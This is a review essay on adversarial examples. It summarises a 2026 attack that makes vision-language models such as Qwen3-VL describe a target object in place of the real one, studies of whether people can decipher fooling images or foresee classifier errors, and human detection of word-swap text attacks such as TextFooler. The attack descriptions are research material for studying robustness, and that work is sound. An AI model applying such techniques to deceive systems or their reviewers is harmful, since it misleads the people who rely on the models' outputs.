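Until recently, vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, seemed to withstand targeted attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, show that the models seemed robust because the attacks were weak. These models split an image into patches and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the language part of the model processes. The new attack adjusts the image until each patch's token resembles the token for the patch in the same position in a target image. This both adds the target's content and removes the original's, whereas earlier attacks tended to do only one.

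The strict test required the model to name the target as the main object, confirm that it was present and deny that the original object was there. The figures below are for Qwen3-VL, an openly available model from Alibaba.

| Input | Budget per value (0–255) | Model confirms the target is present | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 2 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Image | 4 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
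| Video | 1 | 70.3% | 35.9% |

An older model from the same family gave similar results for images. Partial successes could also be misleading, because the model often combined the two pictures into one plausible scene. Even when its description completely replaced a dog with a cat, the model described the target image's tabby cat lying on the stone steps from the original photograph. A person who read only the description would have no reason to doubt it, but anyone who looked at the photograph would see a dog.

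These attacks need full access to the model, and Zhang and colleagues did not require them to survive compression or resizing, so the budgets are lower than a practical attack would need. Resistance also varies between models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four smaller open models with a much larger budget, about 13 per value. They made every model misdescribe the picture at least 93% of the time, but they got the models to give a chosen description only 2% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. The 2% may mean that the model is robust or that the attack did not suit it, as with the earlier attacks on Qwen3-VL.

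Zhang and colleagues did not test viewers. The closest evidence on recognition is from Veerabadran and colleagues, whose perturbations barely affected people's choices at a budget of 2. When Guo and colleagues tested whether people notice perturbations, viewers were close to guessing at a total Euclidean change of 1. A budget of 1 per value allows a total of at most about 1.5 in an image of 150,528 values, so people would probably miss the change in a single frame. They might have a better chance in a video, because the attack perturbs each pair of frames separately and the differences could show up as flicker.

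## Can people guess the wrong label a machine will give?

Classifiers rely partly on patterns that people ignore, but people may still be able to work out which label such a pattern would lead a machine to give. For example, a person shown a round golden blob wouldn't call it a bagel, but might well say "bagel" if asked to guess the machine's label.

Researchers had mostly assumed that people could not guess the wrong label a machine would give. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that some of their fooling images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this assumption in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* and concluded that people can often anticipate the machine's answer. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and concluded that people mostly cannot. They agree with Zhou and Firestone on nearly all the numbers but disagree about which ones matter.

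### Thinking like a machine

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. They then showed them the pictures that had produced those answers and asked them to guess the machine's answer for each. They ran eight experiments online with 1,800 people in total, using five sets of images from four earlier studies of attacks on classifiers.

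The first four experiments used 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. These were patterns of regular, often repeated shapes, rather than the images that look like static, and a network called AlexNet had labelled them "pinwheel", "bagel", "baseball" and so on. In Experiment 1, people saw each image with the machine's label and a foil label (a wrong alternative) drawn at random from the other 47. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

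People might guess the machine's label just by matching colours, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Experiment 2 therefore replaced the random alternative label with the machine's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". In Experiment 3a, people had to choose from all 48 labels at once. In Experiment 3b, people chose from the same 48 labels but were asked what the picture was, with no mention of the machine.

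The other experiments covered different kinds of attack:

- In Experiment 4, people saw eight static-like images at once, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins. They picked the static that matched best.
- Experiment 5 used 100 handwritten digits altered by Papernot and colleagues' attack. People in the original study had mostly kept naming the original digit, so Zhou and Firestone took that answer away and asked which of the other nine the machine had seen.
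- The photographs in Experiment 6 had a small patch of noise in one corner, covering about 2% of the pixels, which made a machine label a daisy "jaguar" or a subway train "milk can".
- Experiment 7 used computer models of 3D objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a machine labels "power drill". People saw each object from three angles.

| Experiment | Images | Choices | Mean agreement with the machine | Guessing | Participants above chance |
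|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | Patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% | 91% |
| 3a | Patterns | 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| 3b | Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 90% |
| 4 | Static | 8 images | 29% | 12.5% | 81% |
| 5 | Altered digits | 9 digits | 16% | 11% | 89% |
| 6 | Corner patches | Machine's label or a random one | 73% | 50% | 87% |
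| 7 | 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 60% | 50% | 83% |

Zhou and Firestone reported the percentages in the last column for every experiment, but gave the mean agreement only for Experiment 1. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the other means from Zhou and Firestone's public data.

The results of Experiments 3a and 3b were almost identical, so trying to think like a machine made little difference. In both, people may have picked the label that the picture most resembled, without any insight into how machines work.

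### How a small edge becomes 89%

A participant counts as above chance if they matched the machine more often than guessing would predict, by any margin. In the digit experiment, guessing gives about 11 matches in 100, so 12 are enough. If every participant had a 16% chance of matching the machine on each digit, about 89% of them would get at least 12 matches, which is the share Zhou and Firestone found. Their result is therefore compatible with participants disagreeing with the machine on 84% of the digits on average.

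The threshold is even lower with 48 images and 48 labels, where guessing gives one match on average. Two matches put a participant above chance, even if the other 46 answers disagree with the machine. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with one match as above chance, although they were exactly at chance.

Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a group of blindfolded people would score on this measure. Each guess has a 1 in 48 chance of matching, so the probability of exactly $k$ matches is

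$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^k\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for exactly one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the people with one match gives

$$26.4\% + \frac{37.2\%}{2} = 45\%$$

If people guessed at random, 45% of them would count as agreeing with the machine. In Experiments 3a and 3b, 88% and 90% of participants did, so they were clearly not guessing at random. But none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half of the images, and on average they matched it on fewer than five of the 48.

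Firestone responded to these points in his signed review of the critique by Dujmović and colleagues, and eLife published the review alongside the paper. He points out that most readers would assume guessers score 50% on the headline measure, so a true figure of 45% makes 88% slightly more impressive. He also compares the experiments to a test of a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of the dieters lose some weight, the claim is wrong, however little each person loses.

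The analogy is fair, and it also shows that the headline measure leaves out the size of the effect. Someone deciding whether to go on the diet would want to know how much weight people lost. Similarly, a reviewer needs to know how often her guess will be right, which she can estimate from the mean agreement.

A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, takes a third approach and counts only participants whose individual scores were statistically significantly above chance. By this standard, the share of participants above chance falls from 98% to 81% in Experiment 1, from 91% to 31% in Experiment 2 and from 81% to 8% for the static images. These figures are not directly comparable with the originals, because at most a few percent of people guessing at random would pass the stricter test. The static-image experiment had only eight images, and a participant had to match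 five of them to pass, so the 8% mostly reflects how short the experiment was.

### Two labels or forty-eight

An agreement of 74% sounds like a real skill and 10% sounds like failure, but they turn out to be about the same ability measured with lists of different lengths. We can check this with d′. As before, impressions vary along a bell curve, and people pick the label that seems to fit best. Here d′ is the average advantage of the machine's label over each of the others. The formula for a choice between two gives

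$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;z(0.74) \approx 0.92$$

With 48 labels, the machine's label has to beat 47 others at once. If $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve at a given point and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below that point, the probability is

$$P = \int \phi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{47}\,dx \approx 0.12$$

The predicted agreement of 12% is close to the 10% that people achieved. Firestone says in his review that people answered too quickly to have read all 48 labels, which might account for some of the difference. People therefore see a moderate resemblance between the image and the machine's label, which is often enough for them to pick that label over one random alternative but seldom enough for them to pick it over 47.

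The average also hides large differences between images. In Experiment 3b, Dujmović and colleagues found that most people chose the machine's label for only one image, which was labelled "chainlink fence" and looks like one. People's answers peaked clearly on the machine's label for only eight of the 48 images, and were spread over many labels for most of the others. People's most common choice differed from the machine's label for 75% of the images in Experiment 3a and 79% in Experiment 3b.

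Zhou and Firestone describe the same answers more favourably. For 63% of the images, the machine's label was among the five that people chose most often, compared with about 10% expected from guessing. On average it ranked ninth or tenth, while guessing would put it between 24th and 25th. So a typical picture helps people narrow down the possible labels but not settle on one, as you would expect if they were going by colour and rough shape.

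### Digits, static and patches

The digit result is weaker than the others. According to the blog post, people overwhelmingly answered "8", whatever label the machine gave. This is understandable, because the attack adds bright dots, and an 8 has strokes in most of the places where a dot could fall. If the machine's labels were spread evenly over the digits, always answering "8" would score about the same as guessing at random, so this habit doesn't fully explain the 16%. But it makes it unlikely that people could see which digit the machine would choose.

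For the static images, Zhou and Firestone report that people improved with practice, and they suggest that training might help people decipher such images. Another explanation, from the blog post, is that people could rule out images they had already used, since all eight stayed in view for all eight labels. Both could be true, but ruling out images doesn't help someone who sees no resemblance, because pairing eight images with eight labels at random still gives one match on average. In the blog post's analysis, the trend line starts at about 24% on the first label, when there was nothing to rule out, which is about twice what guessing would give.

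People did well on the corner patches because the noise sometimes looks like a miniature version of the object the machine reports, as the attack's inventors had noticed. The blog post shows patches in which a small fish or a milk container is visible. Some of the 3D objects also hinted at the wrong label, such as a dog with a snake-like texture that the machine labelled "Indian cobra". In such cases the machine responds to something that is really in the picture but gives it far too much weight.

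### Changing the wrong answers on offer

If people guess the network's label from a few visible features, they should do much worse when the other options share those features. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 patterns and 200 new participants. One pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. Half the participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels. The other half chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing curve.

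With random foils, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the chosen foils, agreement fell to 28.5%, which is only just distinguishable from guessing. The network had picked its label from 1,000 labels that included all of these foils, so changing the foils shown to people did not affect its label.

This also casts doubt on Zhou and Firestone's conclusion from Experiment 2 that people appreciate "deeper features" of the images than colour. The foil in that experiment was the machine's second choice. But a network that is more than 99% confident in its first choice gives the second almost no weight, and there is no reason why people should find that label the most tempting.

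Firestone objects in his review that the test is close to circular, because the researchers picked foils that looked right to them and other people agreed. Dujmović and colleagues accept this danger and don't claim that agreement would fall to chance with all 1,000 labels. The result can even be read as support for Zhou and Firestone. People chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time and each of the three foils 23.8% on average, so they chose it slightly more often than labels that researchers had handpicked from nearly a thousand for their resemblance to the picture. The machine's label clearly isn't arbitrary, but a person can't tell it apart from several others that fit equally well.

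The choice of image matters as much as the choice of foils. Nguyen and colleagues had made five patterns for each label, and the network classified all five with equal confidence. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to pick the most and least convincing pattern in each of ten sets. Two new groups of 100 then tried to guess the machine's label, with random labels as foils. The group that saw the most convincing patterns did far better than chance, while the group that saw the least convincing ones did significantly worse than chance. For "tile roof", agreement with the machine's label was 75% for the pattern used in the previous experiment and about 17% for a different one.

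*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), an earlier version of the critique, found similar variation when people chose from ten labels. Agreement ranged from 5% to 59%, depending on the pattern. People rated their confidence as low throughout, whereas the network's was 99.6%.

### Images that nobody can decipher

People guess no better than chance on some kinds of fooling image. Dujmović and colleagues' third experiment compared images made to fool a network that recognises objects with images made to fool one that reads handwritten digits. With ten labels, random guessing would give 10% agreement with the network. Agreement averaged 26% for the object images, 13.5% for digit images made of regular patterns, and 10.4% for digit images that looked like static. A habit of answering "0" or "1" may partly explain the 13.5%.

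For the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made their own static images. They started from random pixels and followed the network's gradient until the network was more than 99% confident in a label. Participants saw three of these images at a time and tried to find, for example, the one the network labeled a robin. They did no better than guessing, and they picked none of the images significantly more often than chance.

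Firestone calls this the most interesting experiment in the paper and accepts that people were at chance. He thinks human eyes are not sharp enough to pick up the pattern, in which case we would learn little from the result about how people recognise objects. He and Zhou had given a similar reason for doubting that anyone could find the gibbon in the perturbed panda. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight can't be the main reason in general, because machines also fail on images with obvious changes, such as altered colours. This is true, but eyesight may still have been the problem with the static.

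Zhou and Firestone had also proposed, in their "knowable noise" conjecture, that an attack will tend to produce images that people think resemble the target if three conditions are met: the noise is visible, the image is robust and fools other systems too, and the system under attack recognises ordinary pictures about as well as people do. The new static images are a poor test of this, because following one network's gradient does nothing to ensure that an image will fool another.

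The fifth experiment is a better test. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. With random foils, people again did better than chance. The researchers then asked 20 other people what each image looked like and chose new foils based on their answers. With these foils, people's agreement with the networks fell below chance. People agreed with each other more than with the networks.

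The conjecture holds if "resemble" means only that the machine's label fits better than a random one, but not if it means that people would come up with the label themselves or prefer it to the obvious alternatives.

### What the two sides still disagree about

In his review, Firestone says that he and Zhou set out to show only that these images are not totally unrecognisable, and that every reanalysis supports this. Average agreement was above chance in all eight experiments. He also reports that Nguyen wrote to them and conceded that "totally unrecognisable" might have been an overstatement.

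Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that unrecognisable images can be made, which is still true, and had noted that some of their images are recognisable once you know the label. They also point to stronger statements by Zhou and Firestone, such as "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices". Zhou and Firestone toned down at least one claim before publication. Their 2018 preprint, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, calls human intuition a "far more reliable guide" to machine errors than people had imagined, and the published version drops the word "far".

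The larger disagreement is about whether people and networks recognise objects in similar ways. Zhou and Firestone take the overlap as a sign of some meaningful similarity, while Dujmović and colleagues think the two can reach the same label in quite different ways. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, asks whether people who could recognise the features that machines use would sort objects into categories by them.

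To help explain their results, Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People can make these two judgements separately, but a classifier can't, because it must always give one of its labels. People who must choose from a list are under the same constraint, so they may choose the machine's label, such as "bagel" for a blob, without believing that it is correct.

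Later studies have extended the question, including to sound and, in *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), to ordinary photographs. Bowers has continued the wider argument about networks as models of human vision. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the match between networks and human vision.

### What a reviewer could do with this ability

Participants in these experiments knew that the machine had given a surprising answer, and they had a list of options that included it. Reviewers usually don't have this information.

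A reviewer who is shown the machine's label doesn't need to predict it. She only needs to recognize that, for example, a blob labelled "bagel" is not a bagel. Prediction would help only if she saw the image without the label, and she would then have to consider every label the machine could give. With the same d′ of 0.92 and 1,000 labels, the earlier formula (with 999 in place of 47) gives a success rate of slightly over 1%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is a rough extrapolation, and she would do much better on a few images, such as the chainlink fence, but she would nearly always name the wrong label.

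Zhou and Firestone reply that real situations often limit the possible labels. For example, someone who sees odd marks on a speed limit sign knows that the machine will probably read it as another speed limit. This is reasonable, but in their digit experiment, which is the closest to this situation, people matched the machine only 16% of the time with nine options. A driver or safety inspector who noticed the marks would do better to assume that the machine might read any number.

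The ability is also limited to changes that people can see. Zhou and Firestone chose attacks with visible patterns because they consider these more likely to work in the real world. With faint perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues' participants leaned only slightly towards the target, even when they could compare two copies. Such a weak impression would not help a reviewer who has only one copy and doesn't know that "cat" is the label in question.

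Predicting the wrong label is most useful when an attack puts a small picture of the wrong object into the scene. Zhou and Firestone mention a sticker that looks quite like a toaster and makes a classifier label a banana "toaster". A person could probably guess that error, and might use such guesses to decide which objects to keep out of a camera's view. But they would have noticed the sticker anyway, which is enough to make them check the machine's answer.

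Explanations of the machine's decision might help with less obvious cases. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* that people tend to assume an AI system makes decisions the way they do. In their study, people caught more of the system's errors when they saw either example images or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the decision. The two benefits did not add together when people saw both.

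An attacker who expected reviewers to guess well could also use people to find images that humans can't decipher. Zhou and Firestone suggest this method to help researchers build better tests. Dujmović and colleagues needed only 100 people, choosing from five patterns per label, to find a set on which human guesses were worse than chance. The network was still more than 99% confident about every pattern in the set.

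## Can people tell which inputs a machine will get wrong?

Knowing that a machine will probably mislabel a picture is more useful to a reviewer than guessing which wrong label it will give. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs and gets 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 100. If she picks them at random, she will find about five of the errors. If she can tell which photographs the machine is likely to get wrong, she will find more, even if she can't guess the wrong labels. Zhou and Firestone could not measure how well people predict these errors in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, because their participants already knew that the machine had given surprising answers.

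### Photographs chosen because a classifier fails on them

Several tests of whether people can predict a machine's mistakes use the natural adversarial examples that Hendrycks and colleagues collected, such as the swimming alligator. Their test set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, chosen so that confusing any two would be a serious error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They kept a photograph only if it fooled two versions of a standard network, ResNet-50, and neither gave the correct label a probability above 15%.

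Many of the remaining errors come from an object's surroundings. Classifiers associated feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels because the pairs often appear together in the training photographs.

A network not used in the filtering labelled about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal photographs from the same categories right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%, based on the graduate students who assembled the set.

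The best models now classify most of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.6% accuracy for a Meta model that matches pictures to category names without training on ImageNet's labels. The smallest model in the same family scored 62.4%, so a small classifier may still fail on many of these photographs. The large model will have its own natural adversarial examples, which someone could collect by using it to repeat the filtering. But a reviewer who had learned from ImageNet-A what fools a machine would now be wrong about most of the photographs in that set.

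### Untrained observers and natural photographs

In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) ran five experiments testing people with no special knowledge of the subject on natural adversarial examples. Machines may label a photograph of a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, for example, and one of a straw beach umbrella as a broom.

In Experiment 1, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. They could have done this just by picking the pictures that looked unusual for their category. In Experiments 2 to 4, participants therefore had to predict how the machine would misclassify each picture, and they could do that too. An umbrella can look odd without reminding anyone of a broom, so people must have used more than a general sense of oddness.

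The first four experiments asked people to choose between two options. In Experiment 5, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to a reviewer's job, and people could still anticipate the machine's errors. Nartker and colleagues conclude that ordinary people can sense how easy or hard a photograph is to classify, and suggest that this could help teams of people and machines.

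The choice of photographs probably made the task easier than real review. The ImageNet-A filter keeps only severe failures and removes images of middling difficulty. A classifier in use also makes many narrow mistakes on pictures much like ones it gets right, and those should be harder to spot.

### Expecting the machine to be right

Folke and colleagues found a much less encouraging result with the same kind of photograph. They asked 160 people to predict which of two labels ResNet-50 had given to each of 89 pictures. The model had correctly labelled 30 ordinary photographs and mislabelled 29 other ordinary photographs and 30 from ImageNet-A. One option was always the model's label. The other was the true label if the model was wrong, or the category it was most likely to confuse with the true one if it was right.

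Forty people had no help, and another forty saw saliency maps. A third group saw four example photographs, two from each category offered, and the last group saw both the examples and the maps.

Folke and colleagues report their results as coefficients on a log-odds scale. For ImageNet-A pictures without help the coefficient is −1.06, which converts to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.06}} \approx 0.26$$

The table converts the others in the same way. The figures are for a typical participant and category, so they may differ slightly from the raw averages.

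| Help | Machine wrong, ImageNet-A | Machine wrong, ordinary photograph | Machine right, ordinary photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

On pictures the machine got wrong, people without help scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, because they usually picked the true label. Folke and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that machines decide as people do. That assumption helped people when the machine was right, but the machine got two thirds of the pictures wrong.

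This result can be reconciled with Nartker and colleagues' if people can sense which pictures are harder but still expect the machine to classify most of them correctly. Folke and colleagues' participants predicted an error for 26% of the ImageNet-A pictures and for only 3% of the pictures the machine got right. If we treat these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate, d′ is about 1.3, so people could distinguish the two kinds of picture fairly well but were very reluctant to predict a mistake.

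A reviewer can get around that reluctance by ranking the pictures instead of giving a verdict on each. With a d′ of 1.3, the reviewer with 1,000 photographs could check the 100 that seemed most likely to fail and find about 22 of the 50 errors, compared with five in a random 100. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because Folke and colleagues' participants saw the machine's wrong label among the options, and a label like "breastplate" next to a picture of an accordion may have suggested an error.

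### Why maps and examples did not add up

On the log-odds scale, maps raised the score for ImageNet-A pictures by 1.01 and examples raised it by 0.46. If the two benefits had simply added together, people with both would have reached

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-1.06+1.01+0.46)}} \approx 0.60$$

People given both maps and examples reached 47%, slightly less than with maps alone. The experiment doesn't show why. Both kinds of help may have given people much the same warning, that the machine might classify the picture differently than they would, so the second would add little. People who had both also had more to take in, with a map for the picture and one for each of the four examples.

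The examples may also fail to teach people. A program chose them to teach a simulated learner to predict the machine's answers, and that learner was a modified copy of the machine, a ResNet-50.

As the last column of the table shows, the help also made people more suspicious of pictures that the machine had got right. With examples, this outweighed the gain on the machine's errors, so d′ fell from 1.3 to 0.8. It rose to 1.6 with maps and fell to 1.1 with both. Among 1,000 photographs with 50 errors like those in ImageNet-A, people with no help would predict about 13 of the errors and raise 26 false alarms. With maps they would predict 24 and raise about 50 false alarms, and with examples they would predict 18 and raise 110.

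Folke and colleagues suggest that maps helped more with ImageNet-A than with ordinary errors because the machine attends to stranger features in ImageNet-A images. The difference was small, though. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) used a similar task and found no clear distinction between the two kinds of error in its pilot work.

Other studies of visual explanations have been less favourable. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), people tried to guess the wrong label a machine had given, and visual explanations lowered their accuracy from 73% to 63% in the second of two experiments. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that people learned from saliency maps about some features a network was sensitive to, but the maps helped them very little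 in predicting its output on new images.

The new images are the harder test. Nobody can draw a saliency map until the machine has classified the image, and by then a reviewer could check the label. Maps would help her decide which images to check only if they taught her something she could apply to images without maps.

### Practice, feedback and a rule that ignores the picture

People might learn a machine's weaknesses by watching it succeed and fail. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, tested this with a classifier that labels pictures as being about baseball or not. For each picture, the 149 participants gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's, and then saw its actual answer. The classifier was correct on 14 of the 20 pictures in each of three blocks, so anyone who always predicted a correct answer would score 14 per block.

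In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours, the pictures closest to it in the classifier's feature space.

| Mean correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Picture, with neighbours from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting that the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

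People who saw only the picture never scored as high as the rule that ignores it. They gained a point on the rule for each error they foresaw and lost one for each false alarm, so a score of 12.8 means false alarms outnumbered the errors they foresaw. Someone who predicted errors on three random pictures in each block would also average 12.8. The participants may still have had some slight ability to predict errors, but there is no sign of it in their totals, even after 40 pictures with feedback.

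Neighbours helped, but only enough to beat the rule by 0.3 points in the last block. They also made people worse at judging for themselves whether a picture showed baseball. Accuracy on that question was 98.9% in the first block and fell to 92.4% and 93.4% once neighbours appeared. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), a preprint of the study, reports that accuracy on two pictures fell to 73% and 56%, compared with 99% for people who saw no neighbours. The researchers had deliberately chosen pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other category. Showing reviewers how the machine groups pictures can therefore lead them towards its mistakes, even when nobody has altered the pictures.

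In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) compared people's predictions about an AI and a human player in a video game where the player lands a spaceship between two flags. After playing the game themselves, 119 students watched the first half to three quarters of each recorded landing attempt and predicted whether it would succeed. Half of the attempts were by the AI and half by a human player, and both succeeded 60% of the time.

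The students correctly predicted the outcome of 68% of the human landings and 59% of the AI's. Predicting success every time would have been about as accurate for the AI's landings. The gap was similar whether or not the students knew who was flying, so it probably came from the AI's unfamiliar technique. The AI tended to land outside the flags and slide across the ground into place, whereas people usually tried to steady the ship over the centre first.

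The students wrongly thought they had predicted both players equally well. Those who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. Playing a lunar landing game is very different from recognising photographs, but a reviewer who is good at recognising pictures could easily make the same mistake about her ability to predict a classifier.

### Which failures people foresee

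People are best at foreseeing failures when they can see a reason for them, such as a misleading shadow, a cluttered scene or an object in a strange place. In *Perspective*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built a tool that helps people find atypical pictures by showing them typical ones for comparison. Commercial image classification services had difficulty with the resulting collection of 10,000 atypical pictures. The features that the researchers' own classifiers relied on largely matched the reasons people had given for calling a picture atypical. Unusual content was the most common reason, ahead of problems such as poor lighting or a hidden object.

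People are much worse at foreseeing failures on pictures that they find easy. Glasgow and colleagues' participants recognised about 98% of the pictures correctly, so they had almost no difficulty of their own from which to judge the classifier's. In *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*, Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) applied 17 visual changes to pictures of tools. None of the changes made the tools much harder for people to recognise, but almost all of them worsened the performance of nearly all six classifiers tested, often severely. The errors that people expected from the classifiers were closer to human errors than to the classifiers' actual errors.

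People also misjudge where language models will fail. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and predicting where else it would succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give it, because its failures did not follow the pattern people expected.

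In two studies cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), errors on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than errors on hard ones did. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) suggests that people expect a machine to find someone who is partly hidden or in an odd posture because they can easily do so themselves. A reviewer may become more cautious after such an error, but she still won't know which easy-looking picture the machine will get wrong next.

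Better classifiers make the reviewer's job harder in one way, because errors become rarer but false alarms do not. If only 10 of the 1,000 photographs cause errors, Folke and colleagues' unaided participants would predict about 29 errors, and three of those predictions would be correct. Another machine could do this task instead. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) train a "mentor" network to predict when a second network will fail, including on adversarial images.

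People are worst at predicting a classifier's errors when someone has deliberately altered the input to fool it. A faint perturbation doesn't make a photograph look any harder to classify, and an attacker can start with one that looks very easy. A reviewer who checks the pictures that look difficult would then miss the attacked ones more often than if she had chosen at random.

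## Do people notice adversarial text and sound?

An attacker can alter a photograph by amounts too small to see, such as raising a pixel value from 0.500 to 0.508, but text has no equivalent because there is no intermediate step between "film" and "films". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never completely indistinguishable. A reader who has the original could find nearly any change. Without it, she can only judge whether the text looks odd, and she may not realise that its meaning has changed.

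### How a word swap fools a classifier

A sentiment classifier labels a review as positive or negative. TextFooler, a common attack, ranks the words in a review by how much they influence the classifier, then replaces the most influential ones with similar words until the label flips. To find similar words, it represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and measures how closely two vectors $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

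$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Vectors that point the same way score 1. TextFooler accepts scores as low as 0.5, which allows an angle of 60 degrees between the two words' vectors.

In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, a reviewer writes "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Changing "film" to "films" flips the classifier's label. A reader would take either version as advice not to see the film, and would probably think the extra "s" was a careless mistake.

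In another example, TextFooler changed a film review's praise from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label went from positive to negative. Most readers would agree with the new label, because "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms, so the classifier has arguably made no mistake. Tramèr and colleagues described the same situation for images, where changing the input also changes the right answer. The word "motorbike" might still make a reader suspicious.

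An adversarial edit can make text look odd or change its meaning, and these are separate problems. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, but the line still looks natural. Changing the opening to "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but looks wrong.

### 378 readers and nine attacks

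Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran the largest test of how readers judge such texts. They applied nine word-replacement attacks to classifiers trained on film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. All the attacked texts had fooled a classifier, and none was longer than 50 words.

Each of the 378 participants first saw five attacked and five untouched texts, one at a time and in random order. They labelled each text positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They then saw four more attacked texts, were told how many words had changed in each, and had to select that many words as their guesses. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals.

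| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers called the text altered | Changed words found, number known | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 1.99 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 2.67 |
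| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 2.58 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 2.11 |
| Untouched texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |

Readers called 60.3% of the attacked texts altered, but also 21.4% of the untouched ones. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives

$$d' = z(0.603) - z(0.214) = 0.26 + 0.79 = 1.05$$

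This is slightly above the 0.88 for the M-Attack-V2 images at the smaller budget. If attackers altered 10 of 1,000 reviews, at these rates a reader would flag six of the ten, along with 212 unaltered reviews.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed how people understood the 28.1% of attacked texts that readers gave a different label. But readers also mislabelled 11.2% of the untouched texts, so the attacks can't have caused all of those differences. Because readers had only two labels to choose from, it is also hard to tell whether the attacks reversed a text's apparent sentiment or made it unclear. Accuracy would fall from 88.8% to 71.9% if the attacks had reversed the sentiment of about 22% of the texts, or if they had made 44% so muddled that readers guessed.

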